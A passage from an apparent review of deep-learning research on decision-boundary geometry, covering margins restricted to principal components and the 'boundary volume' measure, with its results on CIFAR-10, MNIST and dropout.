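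They repeated this step as DeepFool does, but moved only a quarter of the way each time and kept pixel values within their allowed range. Three to eight directions were enough.

| Group of networks | Ordinary input margin | Margin along principal components |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Network in Network, flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| Fully connected, CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.23 |
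| Average of all eight groups | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The restricted margin was the better predictor in seven of the eight groups. The correlation fell when the researchers used principal components that account for less variation, and it became negative for the CIFAR-10 VGG networks. They also found that networks of different depths can follow separate trends, so a larger restricted margin does not always mean higher accuracy when depth varies.

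The restricted margin does not measure robustness to adversarial examples. Excluding most directions can't make the measured distance to the decision boundary smaller, but it can make it larger, and an attacker can still use the excluded directions. A network can therefore have a large restricted margin and high test accuracy even though a tiny perturbation in an excluded direction changes its predicted label.

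### Measuring how much boundary there is

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, published in March 2026 by Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, measures the size of the decision boundary within a chosen region. The paper calls this size a volume, though in three dimensions it would be a surface area. A thin layer extending $\epsilon$ to either side of a smooth boundary has a volume of about $2\epsilon$ times the boundary's size. The researchers draw random points from the region and calculate the share that lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. For a fixed small $\epsilon$, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's size.

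The share is $1 - S(\epsilon)$, computed for random points in the region instead of data points. Boundary volume therefore depends on how steeply $S$ falls at first, while the average margin depends on the whole curve. A network could have both a large boundary volume near the data and a large average margin if a few inputs were very far from the boundary.

The researchers sampled points from three regions: the whole input space, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around boundary points on straight lines between training images of different classes. For each measurement, they drew 100,000 points and used the fast gradient sign method to check whether the boundary was nearby. If the attack failed, they counted the point as far from the boundary, so the method tends to underestimate the volume near the boundary. Results for the whole input space were too noisy to be useful.

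They then trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the highest test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with the dropout rate, even at rates where accuracy was still improving. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern across data sets.

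The abstract describes boundary volume as "inversely proportional" to accuracy in convolutional networks, a stronger claim than these results support. In most experiments, the researchers also trained the networks longer at higher dropout rates, so dropout may not explain all the changes in volume. They did not compare boundary volume with robust accuracy or average margins, and its value as a measure of robustness remains untested.
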